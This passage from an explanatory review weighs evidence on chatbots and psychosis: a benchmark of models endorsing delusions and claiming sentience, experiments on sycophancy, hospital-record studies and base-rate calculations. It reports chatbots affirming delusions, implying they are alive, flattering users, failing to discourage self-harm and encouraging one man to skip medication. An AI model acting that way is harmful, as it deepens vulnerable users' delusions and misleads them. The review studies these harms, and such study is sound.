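| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 61.7 |
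| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 82.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 76.6 |

The first row is a poor baseline because the researchers chose the excerpts for their bad replies, so the original chatbots were bound to score high. Even GPT-4o did far better when it answered the same messages again. Compared with the second row, which is a fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 is far better and Grok 4.20 is worse. Newer models from the same company were not always better either. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The figures cover only models available by May 2026.

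Even GPT-5.4 affirmed the user in most replies. That isn't necessarily a fault, since affirming someone can mean responding kindly to their distress without accepting the delusion, as a therapist probably would.

Behaviour worsened in longer conversations. When the researchers included 100 earlier messages before an excerpt, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content, which includes claims of sentience and mystical themes, rose by about four percentage points. With 350 earlier messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of the relevant replies, up from 30.0%. A test on 20 messages may therefore underestimate how badly a model behaves when people exchange thousands with it. The test also leaves out the memory features and hidden instructions of commercial chatbots, which could be one reason GPT-4o did better in the test than in real use.

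The test may also be too harsh in one respect, because each model had to continue a conversation in which a different chatbot had already agreed with the delusion, perhaps many times. A cautious model might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

One of the models, Qwen3.5, displays its intermediate reasoning, which gives a clue to why some replies go wrong. It often treated the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. That answer would suit fiction, but a user who believes the chatbot is alive could take it as confirmation.

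### Did the chatbots' replies move the users?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues used the logs of the same 19 people to study whether the chatbots influenced them or only echoed them. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades as the conversation goes on. The model includes influence from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages.

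When they removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data much less well. The chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The users' effect on the chatbots was strong but faded almost at once, while the chatbots' effect on the users was weaker at first but lasted longer. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbots' earlier endorsements multiplied the odds that a user's message would be delusional by about 1.5.

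The largest influence was that of chatbots on their own later messages. A chatbot's earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, which fits the finding in *DelusionEval* that longer conversations go worse. A chatbot that has called a user a prophet may do so again because it has already said it, even if the user hasn't mentioned it since. If so, a chatbot that became less sycophantic could still sustain a delusion it had already endorsed.

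Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, however, that prediction is not the same as influence. The labels also contain many errors, and the labelling program missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. Suppose that Nadia, the invented student, hints at her earthquake code in a message that the program fails to flag. The chatbot restates the idea plainly, the program flags the reply, and Nadia then states the idea plainly too. The statistical model would count this as the chatbot influencing Nadia, although she believed in the code all along and the chatbot only made her belief easier to detect. Such errors could produce at least part of the apparent influence.

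The labels also don't measure how firmly people believed what they typed. A user who discusses the code for three hours will write many delusional messages whether or not her conviction grows. The analysis is therefore moderate evidence that chatbots prolong delusional conversations and weak evidence that they strengthen delusions.

### Experiments on ordinary users

Random assignment avoids these problems. If chance decides whether someone talks to a sycophantic chatbot or a more neutral one, the two groups should start out alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot.

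Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants each described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who had the other one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The differences in feeling in the right were larger, at 43% and 62%.

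Some of this gap may exist because the non-sycophantic reply lowered participants' confidence, not only because the sycophantic reply raised it. In the imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply told participants that they were in the wrong. The experiments show that the choice between an agreeable and a critical reply matters, but they provide less evidence of how much agreement alone affects someone.

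One of the three experiments also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. This made no significant difference to how right participants felt, so agreement from a chatbot seems to work much like agreement from a person.

Chatbots can also change political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their view, for example on gun control, and how certain they were of it. Each then talked with a randomly assigned chatbot, which was either an ordinary one, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's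 views more extreme and more certain, and the challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbot and considered it unbiased.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the conversation more because of a sycophantic chatbot's validation, but changed their opinions because of its one-sided choice of facts. This supports the theoretical result of Chandra and colleagues that a chatbot can mislead its user with only true statements. It also suggests that removing the compliments from a chatbot's replies would not remove their effect on beliefs.

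Chatbots can also weaken strange beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans briefly discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. However, people with delusions don't respond to evidence as these participants did.

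Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 adults discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked how much effort they expected a conversation with a particular person to take. They conclude that sycophantic chatbots make human company seem harder work and less rewarding. If this led people to withdraw from friends, it could matter for psychosis, but an expectation about one conversation is weak evidence that someone would spend weeks alone.

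### How far this is from psychosis

These experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can make people more confident even if they have no mental illness. This counts against the view that chatbots only reflect what users already think. But feeling more certain about gun control is not a mild form of psychosis, and the experiments on quarrels did not test whether participants would keep their firmer opinions after hearing a good counterargument.

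The experiments also involved far less conversation than the chat logs. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) could end their chat after two and a half minutes. In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths with 557 people, the median participant finished the whole study in 5.4 minutes. One of the 19 people in the chat logs exchanged more than 121,000 messages. The effect of a single conversation might build up over that many exchanges, or it might level off as the user gets used to praise and discounts it. Experiments that last a few minutes can't distinguish these possibilities, and they would also miss any harm from lost sleep.

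Samples of this size are too small to reliably detect even a real risk of psychosis. Suppose a sycophantic conversation tipped one person in 10,000 into psychosis. About 1,200 participants in the experiments on quarrels received sycophantic replies, so the chance that none of them became ill would be nearly 90%. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same risk would produce tens of thousands of cases. Neither the shift in opinions nor the absence of psychosis in these experiments shows whether sycophantic replies can cause psychosis.

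Experiments with patients would be more informative than experiments with the general public. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, whose symptoms improved more with an AI therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. This is evidence that talking to a chatbot can affect symptoms as well as opinions. But the developers built that chatbot to help, the patients had other conditions, and people on a waiting list know they are receiving nothing, so the trial does not show that an ordinary chatbot can make a psychotic illness worse. Testing that directly would mean giving some vulnerable people a chatbot that researchers expected to harm them, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical.

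The experiments are most relevant to people who already have an odd idea but are not ill. Many healthy people hold beliefs that resemble delusions. According to Mehta and colleagues, patients differ from them mainly in how firmly they hold the belief, how much they think about it and how much it distresses them. Agreement made people more certain in the experiments, and users in the logs returned to the same theme for months. A chatbot could plausibly push a half-believed idea towards a delusion by increasing both conviction and preoccupation. But the participants who became more certain started with a quarrel or a political opinion rather than an odd idea.

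## What do patient records and population figures show?

A harm too rare to appear among 1,200 volunteers could appear in a large hospital's records. Researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have searched psychiatric notes for patients who got worse while using chatbots. Each team found at most a few dozen such patients among tens or hundreds of thousands.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the centre's records for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". Psychiatric News reports that 215,712 people received mental health care there between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients with both a diagnosis of psychosis and a relevant mention of AI. These patients were 17 to 81 years old,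 with a median age of 32, and about two thirds were men, according to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a report in a Russian science magazine.

According to the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups. They judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The last 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

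The 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis were 0.013% of the 215,712 people treated, or about one in 7,700. Vanderbilt saw about one such patient every six weeks. The percentage doesn't measure the risk to chatbot users, because the total includes people with anxiety or depression who may never have opened a chatbot. The count of 28 is also probably too low, since the search could find only patients whose chatbot use someone had written down.

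The raters also assigned the chatbot in each of the 28 cases one of the four roles that Torous and his co-authors had proposed. They called it an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in a first episode, but the raters evidently did not think that chatbots had started all 17 illnesses. Even if all three catalyst cases were first episodes, the chatbot had another role in the other 14, and it must have been an amplifier in at least seven of them. In those cases the raters thought that the symptoms had come first and the chatbot had made them worse.

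Sheffield's explanation also starts with the illness. She told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and so are especially vulnerable to a chatbot that supplies some. If this were true of Nadia, the invented student, her illness would have led to her heavy use (account (e)), and that use would then have made her illness worse (account (c)).

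The notes are better evidence for the first half of that explanation than for the second. Suppose Nadia's doctor writes that she discussed prime numbers with a chatbot every night and grew steadily more convinced of her code. A rater would probably call the chatbot an amplifier. But early psychosis often gets worse by itself, and the notes would look much the same if hers had done so while she happened to be using a chatbot. The researchers also acknowledge that their rating scheme has not been clinically validated.

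### Delusions about AI without a chatbot

The 28 patients with no recorded chatbot use are the most valuable part of the Vanderbilt study. A chatbot cannot have worsened the illness of someone who never used one, so AI presumably supplied only the content of these patients' delusions, as the internet did for earlier patients who had delusions about it but had never been online. If chatbots also supply only content to their users, the patients who used them should look like those who didn't, apart from any differences in the kinds of people who use chatbots.

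They did not look alike in one important respect:

| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI-associated psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Лищук gives p-values of 0.03 for the comparison with non-users and 0.006 for that with neutral users, so chance alone would seldom produce gaps this large. But the groups are so small that if two of the 17 first-episode patients had turned out to have had an earlier episode, the difference from the non-users would no longer have been statistically significant.

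Age is a more serious problem than chance, because the patients with AI-associated psychosis were significantly younger than the others. Psychosis usually begins in the late teens or twenties, so a younger group will contain more first episodes regardless of chatbot use. These patients were also more often diagnosed with unspecified psychosis, but this adds little evidence because doctors tend to use that label when an illness is too new to classify.

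Doctors also record different information about different patients. When a 22-year-old arrives in a first episode, the staff want to know what has changed in his life, and they may ask his parents how he spends his nights. When a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years reports that an AI is controlling his thoughts, the staff may adjust his medication without asking whether he uses chatbots. He would then count as a non-user. This difference in questioning could produce a difference like the one in the table even if both groups of patients had used chatbots equally.

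The neutral users are a partial check on this explanation, because staff had recorded their chatbot use too, and few of them were in a first episode. But patients who have attended a clinic for years have long records, which are more likely to include a passing mention of everyday use, such as asking a chatbot for recipes. Patients who arrive in a crisis for the first time are more likely to talk about the conversations that kept them awake.

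The raters' judgement may also have widened the gap. To assign each patient to a group, they had to decide whether chatbot use had made the patient worse. A chatbot will look more important when a patient has no earlier illness to explain his symptoms. If he has already relapsed several times, a rater may attribute the new episode to his existing illness. The high share of first episodes could therefore partly reflect how the raters identified AI-associated psychosis.

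The three groups did not differ significantly in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, although one would expect people in a first episode to have had fewer admissions. Many of them may have been treated for depression or anxiety before they became psychotic, or the groups may have been too small to show a difference. Either way, a first episode of psychosis at Vanderbilt was not necessarily a patient's first contact with psychiatry.

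*Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* examined 29 Quebec court decisions involving a similar kind of patient, but it does not allow the Vanderbilt comparison because it covered delusions about AI and surveillance technology, not chatbot use. It classed AI as central to the delusion in 15 cases. The records linked violence directly to beliefs about AI in nine of those 15 cases and in two of the other 14. This is limited evidence that the theme of a delusion affects what a patient does, because a case could count as central if the person justified their behaviour by reference to AI, which built some of the association into the definition. Violence overall was not significantly more common when AI was central.

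### The rise after GPT-4o

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's documented sycophancy. The period after the release made up about 57% of the study's days, so if cases had arrived at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in it. The probability of 24 or more would have been only about 1 in 800, so the rate almost certainly rose. Cases were about four and a half times as frequent after the release as before.

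The number of people using chatbots rose by a similar amount. OpenAI announced about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. A rough guess is that ChatGPT averaged 100 million users before the release of GPT-4o and 450 million after it. If every user ran the same small risk throughout, we would expect 24 of the 28 cases to come after the release, which is the number observed. With an average of only 300 million after the release, we would still expect 22. These are worldwide figures, and use may have grown differently among psychiatric patients in Tennessee, but growth of this size would be enough to explain the increase in cases without a more sycophantic model.

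Clinicians' attention to such cases grew too. The press began reporting them in the spring of 2025, about halfway through the period after the release. In 2023, a psychiatrist whose patient had strange ideas about a conversation partner on his laptop might not have written "ChatGPT" or "AI" in the notes. By 2026, many psychiatrists would have asked about chatbot use, especially at a hospital where colleagues had already noticed such patients.

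GPT-4o's release date is also an imprecise marker of sycophancy, because the model's notoriously flattering update came in April 2025, 11 months after the original. The search term "ChatGPT" identified 15 of the 28 patients (54%). The other 13 may have used another company's chatbot, or their doctors may have written "AI" when they meant ChatGPT. Four cases came before GPT-4o existed. The before-and-after count is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than its predecessors, though it is compatible with that.

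### What Danish doctors wrote down

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), searched the notes of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which serves about 1.4 million people. They had more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026). They looked for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with 20 misspellings generated with ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT".

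The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The most common possible harm was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to count calories. A few patients had worsening mania. Another 32 patients had used chatbots for apparently constructive purposes, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

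The 11 patients whose delusions worsened are about one in 4,900 of those the service treated, which is close to Vanderbilt's one in 7,700. This agreement means little because both figures depend heavily on what doctors recorded. Only 126 of the 54,000 Danish patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes. If even one patient in ten had used one during those three years, the search would have found only about one in 43 of the users. Østergaard calls his cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he is surely right about the number of chatbot users in his clinics.

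A doctor is much more likely to write down that a patient's chatbot confirmed his delusion than that it helped him with a job application, so the notes may contain a large share of the harmful cases and a tiny share of the harmless ones. We therefore can't conclude that harm is 43 times as common as the study found, or, from 38 patients out of 126, that chatbots harm 30% of the psychiatric patients who use them.

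The number of notes describing possible harm rose clearly over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also accepts that the study does not document a causal relationship. All these patients were already receiving psychiatric care, and some might have got worse in the same month without a chatbot. The study also has no group equivalent to Vanderbilt's non-users, because a search for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" would miss most patients who believed some other AI was watching them.

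Østergaard argues that chatbot use is risky for people who already have a severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The 11 patients in the Danish notes are modest evidence for this, and the case of the young man who skipped his medication with Noah's encouragement is consistent with it. The notes provide hardly any evidence about whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

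### Young adults at risk

Hospital records leave out people who have not become patients. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, through a website that pays research participants, and analysed 952 of the responses. They measured risk with a 21-item screening questionnaire on experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing those experiences are. By its usual cut-off, 28% of the participants were at elevated risk, far more than will ever become psychotic. A high score only means that a clinical assessment would be worthwhile.

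People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried an AI system, but those who had tried one used it more often. Among the 846 users, 22% of the elevated-risk group used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to start six or more conversations a day. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups, although the paper's abstract lists sessions of over 30 minutes among the differences. Frequent short conversations are not much like the all-night sessions in the case reports, so we may learn little from the survey about the most extreme users.

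Elevated-risk users were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46%, compared with 22% of the others), and about half regarded one as a friend. Of the four motives that Buck and Maheux measured, the desire for emotional support correlated most strongly with risk scores (0.33), while getting tasks done correlated much more weakly (0.15).

The early-sign account predicts these results, but they could also appear if frequent chatbot use made people more suspicious, or if loneliness led to both. Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot tell which came first, as they acknowledge. The survey is a little more informative about occasional use. If merely using chatbots unsettled people, users should have scored higher than non-users, but the difference was less than one point on a scale where the average was about 14. With only 106 non-users, the survey could have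 missed a real difference of up to about four points, and the average would also hide a large effect on a few people.

Buck and Maheux then asked about 16 delusion-like experiences with AI. A quarter of the elevated-risk users agreed that "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions", compared with 6% of the low-risk users. The elevated-risk users were also more likely to say they had discovered hidden truths about the world through AI (18% compared with 4%). These answers resemble the reported cases much more closely than any of the data on frequency.

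The survey results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a person who already feels that others control him will score high on the risk questionnaire and then agree that AI has helped him to see it, so both scales partly measure the same belief. Buck and Maheux acknowledge this overlap, which would explain much of the 0.40 correlation between the scales. Second, a healthy person could agree with some of the statements about AI. Anyone who has read about targeted political advertising might agree that "AI systems use data from their users to influence world events". Even the more personal items are ambiguous. About 9% of the low-risk users agreed that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful, but some of them may only have meant that it was good for their self-esteem.

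### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any hospital can. Its post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), as quoted in Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*, estimates that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week.

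OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, or about half a million people a week, counts users who show possible signs of illness while using ChatGPT, whatever the reason, so it does not measure how many cases ChatGPT caused. Many people with a psychotic illness use ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If that rate held among ChatGPT's users, roughly 2.7 million of them would have it, almost five times the number OpenAI's estimate implies, before counting anyone with bipolar disorder. An estimate of 0.07% would therefore be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

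The estimate may also contain many false alarms. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that OpenAI itself calls its figures rough, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cautions that automated analysis may have affected their validity. Because the condition is so rare, if the system wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, five of every seven people counted would be false alarms. It might flag a novelist writing a paranoid character, or a woman asking what to do about her manic brother.

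Together, the two percentages give some indication of how intense these conversations are. Suppose the average user sends 25 messages a week. Then 100,000 users would send 2.5 million messages, of which 250 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These would come from 70 people, an average of three or four each. A few people could have sent hundreds, but most of the 560,000 can't have been in anything like the spirals in Moore and colleagues' chat logs, which often ran to thousands of messages.

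### First episodes that would happen anyway

Some people will have a first episode of psychosis while using a chatbot simply because so many people use chatbots. Estimating how many requires a rate of first episodes that does not depend on AI. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from before ChatGPT existed and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), including psychotic forms of mania and depression.

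The calculation is then short:

- 800 million users × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = about 213,000 first episodes a year.
- The confidence interval gives a range from 176,000 to 254,000.
- Dividing 213,000 by 52 gives about 4,100 a week.

All of these people would fall ill in a year when they used ChatGPT, even if it had no effect on anyone. The true number could be higher, since ChatGPT's users are probably younger than the general population and psychosis often begins in early adulthood. It could be lower if people about to become psychotic are less likely to use ChatGPT, but the survey of young adults shows no sign of that.

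Most of the 213,000 would never make the news, because someone who uses ChatGPT casually and becomes psychotic months later has no reason to connect the two. The reported cases involve heavy use. Suppose that 1% of users, or 8 million people, talk to a chatbot so much that their relatives would call it an obsession. At the ordinary rate, about 2,100 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence, far more than the total number of first episodes in press stories and case reports. If becoming ill also leads people to use chatbots more, as in the early-sign account, even more people would become psychotic during heavy use without any chatbot causing harm.

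So the existence of even hundreds of such cases is not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. But the calculation concerns only timing, so it does not show that any particular case was a coincidence. It also does not show that the rate among heavy users is normal. If heavy use doubled the risk, 4,200 of the 8 million would fall ill each year instead of 2,100, and journalists would still have reported only a small fraction of them.

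The same rate gives a rough upper limit on how many of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's weekly estimate could have a new illness caused by ChatGPT. If just 1% of each week's estimate were such cases, they would add 5,600 first episodes a week to the usual 4,100 among users, more than doubling the number. In a country where half the population used ChatGPT every week, total first episodes would rise by about two thirds. Psychiatrists would be very unlikely to miss such a rise, and Torous said in the Harvard Gazette that the expected wave of patients never came. His remark is not a count, but it makes even 1% look much too high.

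### How large a rise could go unnoticed?

The most direct population-level test would be to check whether more people have become psychotic since chatbots arrived in late 2022. Neither record study measured this, because Bergson and colleagues and the Danish team counted notes that mentioned AI. Those counts could rise while the total number of first episodes stayed level or fell.

A complete count of first episodes would quickly rule out a very large effect. At the pooled rate, the Central Denmark Region's 1.4 million residents should have about 370 first episodes a year. If chatbots had raised that by half, the region would have about 185 more patients a year, which would strain its hospitals.

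A smaller effect would be much harder to find. Suppose 2% of residents use chatbots heavily and heavy use doubles their risk. That would be a serious danger to those users, comparable to risks doctors warn patients about. But it would add only seven or eight cases a year to the region's 370, and that total typically varies by about 19 through chance alone. Comparing a single year before chatbots with a single year after could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 20%.

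Chance matters less in national figures. A country of 100 million people would have about 26,600 first episodes a year, and the same effect would add more than 500, about three times the typical random variation. But over the same years, more people may use strong cannabis, doctors may diagnose psychosis more readily, or a new clinic may bring in patients who would once have stayed at home. Any of these could easily move the total by 2% in either direction, and nobody could tell the cause from the total alone.

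The effect on the yearly number of first episodes also depends on which account of Nadia's illness is true. If chatbots produce episodes that would otherwise never have happened, as in account (a), the number rises and stays higher for as long as people keep using them. If they only hasten episodes, as in (b), the rise is temporary. For example, if chatbots brought forward by six months the illness of one in ten of the Danish region's new patients, the region would see about 19 extra first episodes in total as chatbot use spread, perhaps over several years. The yearly number would then return to 370, although 37 people a year would still lose six months of good health.

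If chatbots only make episodes worse, or only supply their theme, the number of first episodes does not change at all.

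## What evidence could tell the accounts apart?

The table shows what researchers should find if each account of the invented student Nadia's illness were true of most patients. The last column lists the accounts that predict much the same result, so the finding would not help anyone choose between them.

| Finding | Cause or trigger (a, b) | Amplifier (c) | Content only (d) | Early sign (e) | Coincidence (f) | Predict alike |
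|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Heavy use, then first symptoms | Symptoms worsen after heavy use | Either order | First symptoms, then heavy use | Either order | d, f |
| Dose | Heavier users fall ill more often | Heavier users have worse episodes, not more of them | More use brings more chatbot themes, not more illness | Heavier users fall ill more often | No link, unless a shared cause drives both | a, b, e |
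| Total first episodes | Rise lastingly (a) or for a time (b) | No change | No change | No change | No change | c, d, e, f |
| Severity and duration | No clear prediction | Worse and longer than in similar non-users | Same, though the theme may affect behaviour | Heavier users may look worse, because sicker people use more | Same | c, e |
| Stopping use | Fewer new episodes; a current one may continue | Symptoms ease | Illness continues, perhaps with a new theme | Illness continues | Illness continues | d, e, f |
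| Less sycophantic model | Fewer episodes, if agreement does the harm | Milder episodes, if agreement does the harm | Same illness, perhaps other themes | Same illness | Same illness | d, e, f |
| Chatbot themes in delusions | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | All |
| First episodes during heavy use | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | All |

Press stories and case reports mostly describe the findings in the last two rows, which every account predicts. A dose effect would also appear if people used chatbots more because they were falling ill, so it is weaker evidence of causation than it seems.

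Different patients may also fit different accounts. If chatbots triggered 50 of 1,000 first episodes, and heavy use was only an early sign in the other 950, looking only at the average patient would suggest that heavy use is an early sign and miss the 50 episodes that chatbots triggered.

### Dating the first change

The order of events is easiest to establish from time-stamped records. One researcher could read only Nadia's messages and mark her first strange idea. Another, who had not seen the messages, could look for the first bad week in her smartwatch's sleep data, and a third could interview her sister. If Nadia's sleep broke down in December and the long sessions began in January, the early-sign account would gain support. If she slept normally through weeks of long sessions before anything changed, it would become more likely that the sessions caused or triggered the episode.

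Some chat logs should contain a baseline of how a person wrote before the strange ideas appeared. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half of whom had first used chatbots for practical work.

Psychiatrists have tried this approach with search engines. For *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity*, Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues (2020) collected 405,523 Google searches from 36 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 38 with a mood disorder without psychosis, and 31 healthy volunteers. The patients' searches covered the year before their first psychiatric admission. The researchers expected search activity to change as the illness developed, so they compared the last six months with the previous six. The number of searches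 did not change significantly in any group.

This is weak evidence against the idea that people who are becoming psychotic increasingly turn to whatever technology is available. But the study included only 36 patients, and people can't turn to a search engine for company at night as they can to a chatbot. Many of the patients in published chatbot cases also had mania, which the study hardly covered.

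The study also shows that a healthy baseline is hard to find. Over the whole year, the patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder did a larger share of their searching between midnight and 6 a.m. than the volunteers did, so some may already have been unwell when the year began. In the last 12 weeks, the patients used fewer words about perception, anger and death than in their healthier period, although a psychiatrist looking for early psychosis might well have expected more.

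Even an exact date shows only when somebody typed something. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, and to record how they sleep that night. Researchers can't go back and collect these measurements for someone who has already fallen ill.

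### The same patient, months earlier

People who use chatbots heavily may differ from other people in their genes, upbringing or personality. One way around this is a case-crossover study, which compares each patient with themselves at different times. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with an example from Hong Kong. Researchers there checked whether people who had had a heart attack had been taking the antibiotic clarithromycin in the 14 days before it, then checked 100 other 14-day periods in each person's life. A patient's genes are the same in every period, so they can't explain a difference between periods.

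In an invented example, researchers compare each patient's chatbot use in the month before their first symptoms with their use in a month half a year earlier. Thirty patients used a chatbot heavily only in the later month, and ten only in the earlier one. Patients who used it heavily in both months or in neither do not affect the odds ratio, which is 30 divided by 10, or 3.

But chatbot use has been growing everywhere, so some of those 30 would have used a chatbot more in the later month anyway. The researchers therefore repeat the comparison in healthy people of the same age over the same two months. If 20 of them used a chatbot heavily only in the later month and ten only in the earlier one, their ratio is 2. Dividing the original ratio of 3 by 2 gives 1.5, the part that general growth can't explain.

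That 1.5 could still come from early-sign use. The correction assumes that use would have grown equally in patients and healthy people, and Bots and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if patients use more of the suspected cause because they are already getting sicker. Some drug researchers instead compare patients with "future cases", people who will have the same illness a little later. *Association between venlafaxine use and the risk of withdrawal from nonopioid substances* used future cases who had their event 60 to 180 days after the patients they were matched with. Someone who will become psychotic in four months may already be sleeping badly and using a chatbot more, so this comparison would remove part of the early-sign effect. It would remove the whole effect only if the illness increased use as much four months before the episode as in the final weeks, which seems unlikely.

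The method also works best when exposure is brief, like a course of antibiotics, and the outcome is sudden, like a heart attack. Psychosis often develops slowly, and chatbot use may continue for months. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days, with a true fourfold increase in risk. The usual analysis gave odds ratios as high as 7.8. Other statistical methods can remove this bias, but they can't date the onset of a gradual illness. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, advises against same-person designs for long exposures and slow-onset outcomes. These designs are probably best suited to the few chatbot cases with an abrupt onset, such as a mania that began within days.

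### How early-sign use can mimic a dose effect

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a study follows 100,000 young adults, and chatbots have no effect on anyone's health. 100 of them will have a first episode of psychosis this year whatever they do. Among those who stay well, 75% are light chatbot users, 20% moderate and 5% heavy.

The 100 who are falling ill sleep badly, avoid their friends and have a great deal on their minds. In the three months before the episode, 30 of them are heavy users, 30 moderate and 40 light. A researcher who measured use in those three months would find this:

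| Chatbot use | People | First episodes | Episodes per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 74,965 | 40 | 5 |
| Moderate | 20,010 | 30 | 15 |
| Heavy | 5,025 | 30 | 60 |

The rate of illness rises steeply with use and is about 11 times as high in heavy users as in light users. Even an accurate news report of this result could mislead readers about the cause.

The standard remedy is to measure use earlier. If the researcher had asked everyone about their chatbot use a year before, and none of the 100 had yet changed their habits, the rate would have been about 10 per 10,000 in each group. But psychosis can begin more than a year before treatment. If 40 of the 100 had already changed their habits by then, the rates would be 8, 12 and 30 per 10,000. Heavy users would still seem nearly four times as likely to fall ill, even though this example assumes that chatbots are harmless.

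Measuring use further back also makes it easier to miss a real harm. The Danish student began using ChatGPT intensively only about three months before his admission. A study that measured use a year before admission would have counted him as an ordinary user.

### Following people at high risk

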